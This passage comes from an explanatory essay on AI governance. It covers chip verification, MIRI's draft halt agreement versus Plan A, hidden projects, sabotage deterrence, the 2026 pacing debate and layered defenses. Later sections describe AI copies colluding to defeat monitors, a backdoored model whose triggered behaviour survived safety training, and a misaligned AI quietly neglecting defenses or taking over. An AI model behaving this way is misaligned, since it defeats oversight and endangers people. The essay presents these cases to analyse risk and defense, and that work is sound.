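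Governments then have to make sure the chips stay where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two approaches. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting the chips and setting up cameras. Alternatively, manufacturers can build chips that confirm their location remotely. For example, a trusted server could send a chip an encrypted question and time the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. But an owner who wants to hide a chip can refuse to install the necessary software, so the remote method mostly helps with chips that inspectors have already found.

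### Finding out what the chips are doing

A ban on large training runs is easier to verify than a rule about which training is safe. Chips exchange far more data when they train a large model together than when they run a model to answer users' questions. Inspectors could install equipment that limits the traffic between groups of chips. The data center could then run existing models but would struggle to train a large new one.

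If an agreement allows some training, inspectors have to establish that a data center did only the work it declared. One method uses taps, devices that record the data passing through network cables. Inspectors choose some of these records at random, rerun the declared computation on a machine they trust and compare the results. If a data center secretly devotes 1 percent of its work to forbidden training and inspectors rerun 500 randomly chosen pieces, their chance of catching at least one forbidden piece is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. Inspectors therefore need to rerun only a very small share of the work, provided that the taps record all the data.

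Other measures make the taps harder to evade. Power meters can show that chips are doing more computation than their owner declared, and wiping a machine's memory destroys any partly trained model hidden there.

Engineers have only begun to test this equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot of the rerunning method on a single rack of Nvidia chips, while a real agreement would cover data centers with hundreds of thousands of chips. Amodo builds such hardware and has an interest in promoting it. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including the failures. The think tank IFP has recommended that American government and industry coordinate to build one fully verifiable data center, and that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor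 computing abroad without the other side's help. Alexander expects the monitoring technology for Plan A to take one to two years to prepare. Until something like it exists, inspectors would need constant physical access.

### Which of these tasks need AI

| Task | Does it need AI? | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Locating old chips and tracking new ones | No | Matching sales records and searching satellite images |
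| Guarding declared data centers | No | Watching camera footage |
| Telling training from ordinary use | No | Noticing odd patterns in traffic or power use |
| Verifying the details of permitted training | Not strictly, but people would be slow | Reading large amounts of code and records |
| Searching for hidden projects | No | Combining weak clues from many sources |
| Monitoring millions of highly capable AIs | Yes | Reading far more output than people could |

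Only the last task requires AI, and it arises only if the agreement allows highly capable AI to exist. In the other tasks, AI provides information and people decide how to act on it, so tool AI is enough.

AI could be most valuable in protecting secrets during inspections. Developers don't want foreign inspectors to read their code, but inspectors can't verify much without reading it. An AI auditor could examine the code on a sealed computer, report only whether it complies with the agreement, and then be erased along with everything it had read. Because each government would worry that the other had tampered with the auditor, each could supply its own and accept a result only when both auditors agree, though cleverly written code might fool both.

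### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would halt progress toward superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. The draft limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP:

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
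| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | Allowed without either |

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the maximum. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

Nobody would be allowed to keep a cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, 16 of them would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A university group could therefore own a small cluster without inspectors and remain far from a prohibited run.

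The draft also bans research that would lead to more capable general AI or make violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues regret this but consider it unavoidable, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Governments would interview these people, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research.

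The halt could last decades. Possible conditions for ending it include years of demonstrated success in alignment research and strong controls against misuse. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures because, they admit, governments lack the will to sign such an agreement now.

The draft agreement works best if the halt comes before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once one exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. For hacking, dangerous models already exist to some extent. The draft could prevent a successor to GLM-5.3 but not recall the copies people have already downloaded.

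### Plan A's agreement

Plan A would let AI advance slowly and in public to the level of top human experts, then pause development. The United States and China would locate nearly all chips and move them to licensed data centers that auditors from both countries could inspect. Both countries would raise the permitted capability level at the same time and rate. Companies would publish almost everything about how they train their models, but customers' conversations would stay private.

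| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in general AI | Stops | Continues under a rising ceiling, then pauses |
| Research on better methods | Banned | Published |
| Number of AI chips | Can grow under monitoring | Grows enormously under monitoring |
| Intended length | Possibly decades | About a decade, longer if alignment remains unsolved |

Rodriguez and Cox (2026) give Plan A's main figures in their summary of the 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo. About 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centers that countries could declare. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. Plan A's designers put the chance that governments adopt it or something like it at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo estimates that even if governments do, a 15 percent risk of total catastrophe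 would remain.

So money is a minor obstacle. Persuading two rivals to open their most important industry to each other's auditors would be harder. Alexander thinks China would have reasons to accept, since it is behind and an enforced tie would be better than losing. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War, when officials who distrusted each other coordinated constantly. He thinks hundreds of people in each government would have to work together every day, because no treaty could anticipate every question.

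Plan A aims to finish within a decade or two partly because arms control agreements tend to break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

### Hidden projects

A country that wants to cheat would probably set some chips aside before the agreement starts. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that China, by preparing a year ahead, could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. Inspectors might still find the secret project later.

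A small percentage of chips can therefore be a very large cluster. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, 1.5 million H100s would together perform 10²⁶ operations in less than a day. The project would still need skilled researchers, electricity and many experiments before a successful training run. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculated that a hidden project with 1.5 percent of the chips would need more than a decade to produce an AI that gave its owner a decisive advantage. Inspectors would have that long to find it. With a 20 percent chance of finding it each year, they would have about an 89 percent chance of finding it within ten years.

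Plan A's openness helps such a project, which could read every published improvement. To reduce this effect, the plan relies more on additional chips, which stay in guarded buildings, than on better methods, which anyone can copy. Forethought objected that the extra chips would make a race much faster if the agreement collapsed. One participant in the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed tightly limiting the number of chips and slowing research without stopping it, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years. That would leave less computing power for a race, but also less for the safety research that AI is meant to do during Plan A's pause.

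### How better methods erode limits on computing

Any limit on operations becomes weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a model needs C operations today, after t years it needs

C / 3ᵗ.

At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take 10²⁴ in about four years and 10²² in a little over eight. A single discovery can reduce the operations needed faster than the trend does. The transformer alone reduced them by a factor of about seven, equivalent to almost two years of ordinary progress.

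New figures from Anthropic have made this problem look more urgent. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outside estimates had usually been higher. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform that many operations in about four months, and its chips would cost roughly $300 million at the 2025 price, which many governments could afford.

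The day after Kaplan's article came out, backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the disclosure was bad news for most proposed agreements that depend on monitoring chips. Plan A treats published methods as safe because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them, but the disclosure suggests that smaller clusters matter too. Another user replied that the disclosure's wording leaves room for the strongest models, such as Fable and Mythos, to have used more computation. The disclosure doesn't settle how many operations it takes to reach the dangerous abilities, which is what matters. A third user drew what seems the most reasonable conclusion, that hidden projects are easier than Plan A assumed and so its pause could not last as long.

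The disclosure weakens MIRI's draft less, because the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations is a hundred times lower than 10²⁶. But it strengthens the case for the draft's research ban. Without the ban, governments would have to lower the limit every year until they were monitoring ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

A critic in the *AI 2040* discussion wanted Plan A to restrict the spread of new methods as well, with Chinese and American officials stationed in each other's laboratories. Another participant objected that if researchers under that system discovered how to build superintelligence with very few chips, both governments would know the method, and either could use it in secret. The agreement would then hold only if each government feared its own AI enough to hold back regardless of what the other did.

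### Enforcement and the threat of sabotage

Verification reveals cheating but doesn't stop it. Under MIRI's draft, the coalition would restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement, then use diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, members could disrupt a dangerous project by other means, which may include force. This is the draft's answer to Yudkowsky's question about what to do with a country that refuses.

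An open violation by the United States or China would be much harder to handle because both would still have their chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such a country might build superintelligence before anyone could intervene. If the coalition dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this because people would lose the AI they use today.

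Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could deter one another even without a treaty. Each would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI, starting with covert interference in training runs and going as far as physical attacks on data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that the great powers are already in this situation. To make deterrence more stable, they recommend building data centers far from cities and making clear in advance how a conflict would escalate.

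This approach requires very little of AI, and even less trust from governments than an agreement does. But one weakness of the nuclear comparison is that a country retaliates for a nuclear strike after the missiles have been launched, whereas it has to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeds, on evidence that may be ambiguous. Progress inside a company can be difficult to see from outside. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text from a fixed collection before the final stages of training. The models' error has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did in the preceding years. Until OpenAI published the figures in November, outsiders had to infer the change from the models it released.

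A government that can't see its rival's progress may attack too late or attack a harmless project. Inspections would make both mistakes less likely, so deterrence works better as support for an agreement than as a replacement for one. The AI Futures Project combines the two in "mutually assured compute destruction", under which the new data centers would be destroyed if the agreement broke down. Destroying a data center doesn't erase copies of a model stored elsewhere, so the threat works mainly against projects that still need a lot of computing power.

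### Abuse of power

A government that tracks every large cluster and interviews AI researchers could use these powers against its critics. It might label an inconvenient study as forbidden research, or license data centers only for its allies. MIRI's draft also gives two governments control over a technology the whole world uses.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, one to ten people might control it, leaving others few ways to resist. They add that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict the publication of nuclear research. Joint control by several countries, narrow legal powers and public reporting would make abuse harder.

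The comparison supports having an agreement, but it doesn't show that every power in the draft is necessary. Tracking chips affects a few companies, while banning research restricts what people may say to one another. In the *AI 2040* discussion, a member of the AI Futures Project worried that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the dangers of AI. Plan A avoids this by publishing research, but that also informs hidden projects. Governments can't fully avoid both problems, and pressure for a ban will grow as methods improve faster.

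### How much risk each amount of time might remove

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates how the risk depends on political will. His Plan A involves a strong international agreement, as does *AI 2040*, which he later co-wrote. The other plans rely on less cooperation and leave less time for safety work before AI becomes extremely capable.

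| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time to spend on safety | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Major governments, through an international agreement | About 10 years | 7% |
| B | The US government, which protects its companies' lead | 1 to 3 years | 13% |
| C | The leading company, which spends its own lead | 1 to 9 months | 20% |
| D | A few concerned employees at the leading company | Almost none | 45% |

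These estimates are one researcher's judgments, and no data could confirm them. If they are roughly right, the first few months matter most, since moving from Plan D to Plan C cuts risk by 25 percentage points. Moving from Plan C to a ten-year agreement cuts it by another 13 points, which is still about two-thirds of the remaining risk.

Time may not account for all of the difference. If governments reach a serious agreement, companies are probably also more careful and officials better informed. Forcing a ten-year delay on careless developers might therefore help less than the table suggests.

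With competitors only months behind, a company acting alone can carry out Plan C at best. The measured gaps are too short for Plan B's one to three years unless the US government can slow those competitors down or lengthen the lead.

### The 2026 debate over pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

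In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested how the US government could start by restricting AI development domestically. It could order a temporary pause by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers. A looser rule might reserve 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies have to publish, leaving 5 percent for everything else. Alternatively, the government could make companies wait perhaps nine months after training a model before using it to automate AI research.

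In the long run, they prefer a limit on risk, with independent assessors judging each company. Their example is a maximum existential risk of 1 percent per month. This compounds to 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11 percent a year, more than twice the yearly hazard in the earlier 5 percent example. A limit that could stabilize the dangerous period would have to be far lower, and assessors would have trouble measuring such small risks.

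In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's head, Amodei (2026), argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that companies must slow down so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. The law would also limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. To limit the use of AI to improve AI, Amodei favors a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days in which a company may not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones.

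Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

The AI Futures Project replied the next day. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the waiting period but calculated that it would gain little time. Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so progress doesn't stop.

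| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, which Anthropic will try voluntarily | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are median results with wide uncertainty. The first row generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Anthropic is also delaying one large training run by six weeks. In the same model, this gains only two or three days because other research continues in the meantime.

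Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he says little in the second essay about international coordination. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying hard to negotiate an agreement such as Plan A or a full halt. If China proved determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

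Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes a position between them on China. He agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. But he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, so he doubts that companies can make the risk acceptable by managing it carefully.

Lifland has the stronger argument on the numbers. Domestic rules of the kind Amodei proposes would delay development by months, and only someone confident that alignment is nearly solved could consider that enough. American rules would also slow Chinese companies that copy American models, but they would have less effect on a country that copies less. Domestic rules would still be useful beyond the delay, because they would train auditors, put evaluators inside companies and show which limits companies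 can evade. An international agreement would need all of that experience.

Companies and governments would also need a common measure of progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November that laboratories adopt shared limits based partly on how well their models predict text, and wait at each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's record. He finds the measure useful but warns that it leaves out what models later learn from reinforcement learning, such as how to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay below the limit while its models became much more capable.

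Two American companies comparing their records is still far from two governments inspecting each other's data centers. In his November essay, Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. A hotline might keep a misunderstanding from becoming a conflict, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

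## Combining several partial defenses

Software repairs reach some computers too late, reviewers miss errors in safety research, and inspectors may overlook a hidden cluster of chips. Repairs, reviews and inspections could not individually stabilize the dangerous period, but they might do so in combination if a catastrophe can happen only when several of them fail at once. Carlsmith calls this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts", in which many people and AI systems each make some improvement and no single improvement has to be decisive.

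Engineers use the term defense in depth for protecting something with several imperfect layers, so that an attack or accident has to pass all of them. Nuclear plant operators, for example, want a reliable reactor, but they also monitor it constantly and prepare for emergencies. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes similar methods in chemical plants, biosecurity and aviation. Aviation safety experts compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening only when the holes in every slice line up. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), AI developers have adopted the approach too, combining safeguards during training, at release and afterward.

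### What a layer is worth

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The answer is simple if the layers fail independently, meaning that the failure of one makes the failure of the next no more likely. If the layers miss an attack with probabilities m₁, m₂ and so on, the chance that it gets past all of them is

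m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ.

Suppose five layers of defense stand between people who want to misuse a dangerous AI and a catastrophe. The model may refuse to help, its developer may notice the misuse, a supplier may refuse to sell the materials, the police may uncover the plot, and the target's own protection may hold. If each layer stops 80 percent of the attempts that reach it, about one in 3,000 attempts (0.2⁵) gets through all five.

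But if people make 10,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.00032)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 96 percent.

The layers may also share a flaw. For example, all five might rely on the same list of dangerous materials, with an omission that lets every attempt through. If the chance of such a flaw is 10 percent, adding more layers can't bring the total risk below about 10 percent. The table shows the chance of at least one success.

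| Attempts | 5 independent layers | 8 independent layers | 5 layers, 10% chance of a shared flaw | 8 layers, 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 0.03% | 13% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 0.3% | 35% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 2.5% | 96% | 12% |

With five independent layers, cutting the number of attempts from 10,000 to 100 lowers the risk that at least one succeeds from 96 percent to 3 percent, even if no layer improves. With only one layer, the same cut would achieve almost nothing, since at least one of the 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Limiting proliferation reduces the number of attempts, so it can make good defenses much more effective, but it can't replace them.

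Once the layers stop nearly all independent attempts, reducing the chance of a shared flaw lowers the risk more than adding layers does. With eight layers and 10,000 attempts, adding two layers would reduce the risk from 12 percent to 10 percent, while halving the chance of a shared flaw would reduce it to about 7 percent. With only five layers, adding a sixth would help more than halving that chance, cutting the risk from 96 percent to about 53 percent.

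Recovery matters because it can keep a successful attack from becoming a catastrophe. Five independent layers let through about three of 10,000 attempts. If emergency services can contain 99 of every 100 breaches, the chance of at least one catastrophe in those 10,000 attempts falls from 96 percent to about 3 percent.

Recovery can also lower the floor that a shared flaw sets, if people find and repair the flaw after the first breach. They then face one breach instead of 10,000, and the floor falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent. If 20 attempts get through before the repair, the floor is about 1.8 percent. This works only if the attacks come one after another and people survive the first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes incident response as especially important where prevention is difficult, but notes that unforeseen incidents are hard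 to prepare for.

### Attackers who choose their route

These calculations treat attacks like accidents, which happen at random, but an intelligent attacker looks for the weakest path. If a target has ten entrances, nine with five layers of protection and one with a single layer, an attacker who picks an entrance at random succeeds about 2 percent of the time. An attacker who finds the weak entrance succeeds 20 percent of the time, even if the other nine are perfectly protected.

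Some routes avoid several layers at once. Someone who downloads an open-weight model escapes the developer's monitoring and can usually get past the model's refusals. In the five-layer example, the remaining three layers let through 0.8 percent of attempts, 25 times as many as all five would.

Nagaraj and Lee analyze this difference between accident and attack in their mathematical study of AI agents in finance. In their model, when many firms use the same AI model, a method of fooling it becomes more valuable with each additional firm, while the resources needed to find it may stay the same. Better detection may work well against random failures, but it can also push a deliberate attacker with limited resources toward irreversible actions.

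Attackers can also learn by practicing on copies of a defense in private, then attack only when they expect to succeed. Defenders who count failed attempts may therefore think they are safer than they are.

### Layers that fail together

A developer might use one copy of an AI model to write code, a second to review it and a third to watch for suspicious behavior. These layers may fail together, because an input that fools one copy may fool them all, and if the model has hidden aims, the copies may cooperate.

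Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask how far the main AI alignment methods share weaknesses. They point out that if ten methods each fail 10 percent of the time, all ten would fail in one of every ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10 percent of cases if they always failed together. They check seven methods against seven conditions that might make them fail.

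Three of the methods that need the fewest resources share almost all their weaknesses. The first trains AI on human ratings, the second on AI ratings, and the third on signals from a less capable supervisor. All three could fail if AI suddenly became much more capable, if it learned early in training to feign good behavior, or if judging work were hardly easier than doing it.

Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. In debate, AIs argue opposite sides before a judge. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly. Dung and Mai judge that both methods clearly fail under only one of the seven conditions, when the AI generalizes from its training in a dangerous way. Nobody yet knows whether the two methods work well together in a leading model.

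These are judgments, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. But they cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which several layers failed at once. The model misbehaved only when its input contained a particular trigger, and three standard kinds of safety training could fail to remove this behavior even when combined.

Adding a less reliable safeguard can reduce risk more than adding a more reliable one if its failures overlap less with those of the existing safeguard. If the existing safeguard fails 10 percent of the time, adding one that fails 5 percent of the time, but only in cases where the first also fails, leaves a 5 percent chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 30 percent of the time, independently of the first, leaves a 3 percent chance.

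This is a reason to include layers that contain no AI, such as a proof checker, an air filter or the deliberate lack of a network connection. Human approval can be such a layer if the person has evidence beyond the AI's own summary, such as a test result or a second opinion from a different kind of system.

### Reducing the harm from AI that has already spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to reduce the risk. One is to influence which AI capabilities developers create and who gets them. The other, adaptation, is to take those capabilities as given and reduce the harm they do. The paper compares this to climate policy, where countries can both cut emissions and prepare for the warming that still happens.

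Adaptation can work at three points. For an attack on a power grid, international agreements to prosecute attackers could discourage people from trying (avoidance). AI that finds and repairs software flaws could make an attempt fail (defense), which corresponds to strengthening the layers in the earlier example. If an attack succeeds anyway, hospitals with backup power could keep working while engineers restart the grid using a plan they have rehearsed (remedy).

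Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep adapting. People have to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it worked, then start again. This is difficult with AI because it changes quickly. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were well known. Some harm may also be permanent if people fail to stop it in time. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) builds on this work by proposing how to measure resilience, first defining the shock a society has to withstand and the capacities likely to help.

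In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner applies similar reasoning to lead time. The cost of reproducing a given AI capability falls quickly, so she compares an indefinite ban to controlling uranium in a world where a bomb needs less of it every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. She proposes treating the lag between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time to prepare.

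People can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability or by predicting it earlier. If a capability is predicted four months before the first model has it and takes another six months to spread, defenders have ten months. Toner warns that even this may be too little if AI advances very fast, and she doesn't expect the approach to work nearly as well against AI that tries to take over.

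Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more skeptical of restrictions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, and one discovery that makes training cheaper could remove it. Resilience instead spreads defenses across society. They concede that resilience requires many institutions to act, and that the US government has a poor record of organizing such work.

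This is a good argument against relying on restrictions alone, though defenders can still use a delay of a few months to add layers.

### Defensive acceleration

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means developing protective technology in general faster than technology that helps attackers. He wants the protective technology to work without a central authority, because the authority could itself become the danger. He thinks that if attack is easy, the result is either constant conflict or permanent rule by whoever offers protection.

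The program covers physical security, biology, computers and information. Its work on information aims to help people resist manipulation. Critics in AI safety replied that the program might take half a century, while superintelligence could arrive within several years. Buterin found this objection the most convincing and suggested two ways to gain time.

One measure is legal liability, which could extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over during an attack. A company would have to pay if its badly protected servers helped cause a disaster, so it would have a reason to secure them beforehand. Another measure is a way to pause AI hardware. Large AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. Withholding the signatures in an emergency could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Buterin calls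 both measures stopgaps, because work that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

He later applied the program to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and others in which a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases in 2030. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, argues that several modest protections could make this plan fail. Cleaner air might reduce transmission by a factor of 4, immediate quarantine by 3 and stronger immune defenses by 1.5. Together they would reduce it by a factor of 18, which he estimates is enough to stop even measles from spreading. Even a high chance of partial failure might deter an AI that already held a powerful position, because it would have much to lose.

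Buterin names three preconditions. The AI must not control all the local authorities responsible for security, must not be able to hack everyone's defenses at once, and must not have persuaded people that defending themselves is pointless. If any one of these failed, most of the layers could fail together, as with the shared flaw in the earlier example. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, all three would hold only about 51 percent of the time.

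Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", since a powerful AI could take over a system built for hunting. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that armor is better where possible, but points out that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because protecting everyone with body armor isn't feasible. Which approach works better probably depends on the threat. A city can clean its indoor air without identifying any attackers, but no comparable armor exists against an AI that the city's own government trusts.

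### Plans with several ways to succeed

The arithmetic of layers also applies to choosing a strategy. A plan that needs five things to go right, each with an independent 80 percent chance, has about a 33 percent chance of working. If three such plans depend on different things, the chance that at least one works is about 70 percent. Even if dividing the staff among them lowered every 80 percent to 70, that chance would be about 42 percent, still higher than the single plan's 33.

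An international agreement could succeed even if alignment proved too hard to solve soon. Alignment research could succeed without an agreement if it went quickly and developers adopted the results. If both fell short, stronger defenses might still contain an AI that escaped before it became powerful enough to defeat them. Pursuing all three means people don't have to know in advance which of these conditions will hold.

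However, all three strategies need time. If the plans in the example shared one of their five conditions, such as enough time before superintelligence arrives, the combined chance would be about 64 percent, and no number of further plans could raise it above 80 percent. Strategies can also interfere with each other. A government that races to give its most careful company a longer lead may make rivals less willing to sign an agreement. On the other hand, Buterin notes that much of the secure hardware that would protect computers could also help inspectors verify a treaty.

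### Whether the layers would hold against a superintelligence

A layer that stops 80 percent of today's attackers may stop hardly any superintelligent ones. If attackers became so capable that each of the five layers stopped only 10 percent of attempts instead of 80 percent, the share that got through all five would rise from 0.032 percent to 59 percent (0.9⁵). Layers with no shared flaw by ordinary standards might still fail together because they were all designed for weaker attackers.

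Kokotajlo adds that AI would build many of the defenses. If the only superintelligent systems were misaligned, they could fund impressive protective projects while quietly neglecting the ones that would stop them. Abram Demski, another participant in the discussion, doubts that more competition would solve this, because even hundreds of AI companies would train their systems with similar methods and data, so the systems might go wrong in similar ways.

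Tom Davidson replied that the neglect might be visible. Employees could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defenses and ask human experts for their own list. They would have reason to be suspicious if the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed. Kokotajlo thought that managers who already trusted their AI would explain the omission away. He also feared that aligned AI six months behind a misaligned rival would lose. Davidson thought a six-month lag was tolerable because building physical infrastructure and taking over the world would both take years.

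Kokotajlo's objection is strongest against defenses that only a superhuman AI could design. It is much weaker against equipment that people install earlier, with help from AI too limited to plan a long deception. A filter already running in a school doesn't depend on the good will of any later AI. But people have to install it in time, and Yudkowsky doubted in the same discussion that they would. He asked why, if defensive AI naturally stayed ahead of harmful AI, nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged.

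The best answer to the objection that a superintelligence would defeat the layers is that they only have to hold while capability restraint keeps anyone from building one. In that time they would face criminals with downloaded models, escaped AI of limited ability and perhaps a hidden project, all much weaker than a superintelligence. If the layers kept the yearly chance of catastrophe at half a percent, ten years of restraint would carry a total risk of about 5 percent. People could use those years to work out how to align more capable AI.

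All the layers therefore depend on restraint. If an agreement collapsed and developers raced ahead, every layer could weaken within months. The layers can make a collapse less likely, for example by preventing thefts of model weights that would give a hidden project a head start, but they can't rule it out. So defenders have to finish the slow work, such as replacing old software and equipping buildings, while restraint holds.

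Buterin and Kokotajlo agree that there would be more opportunity for defense if superintelligence arrived later, but they disagree about what could protect people once it exists. Kokotajlo thinks the most powerful AI at any time has to be aligned, even if some weaker ones are not. Buterin thinks relying on that is dangerous, and wants people and other AI systems to remain strong enough to resist the most powerful one if it turns against them.
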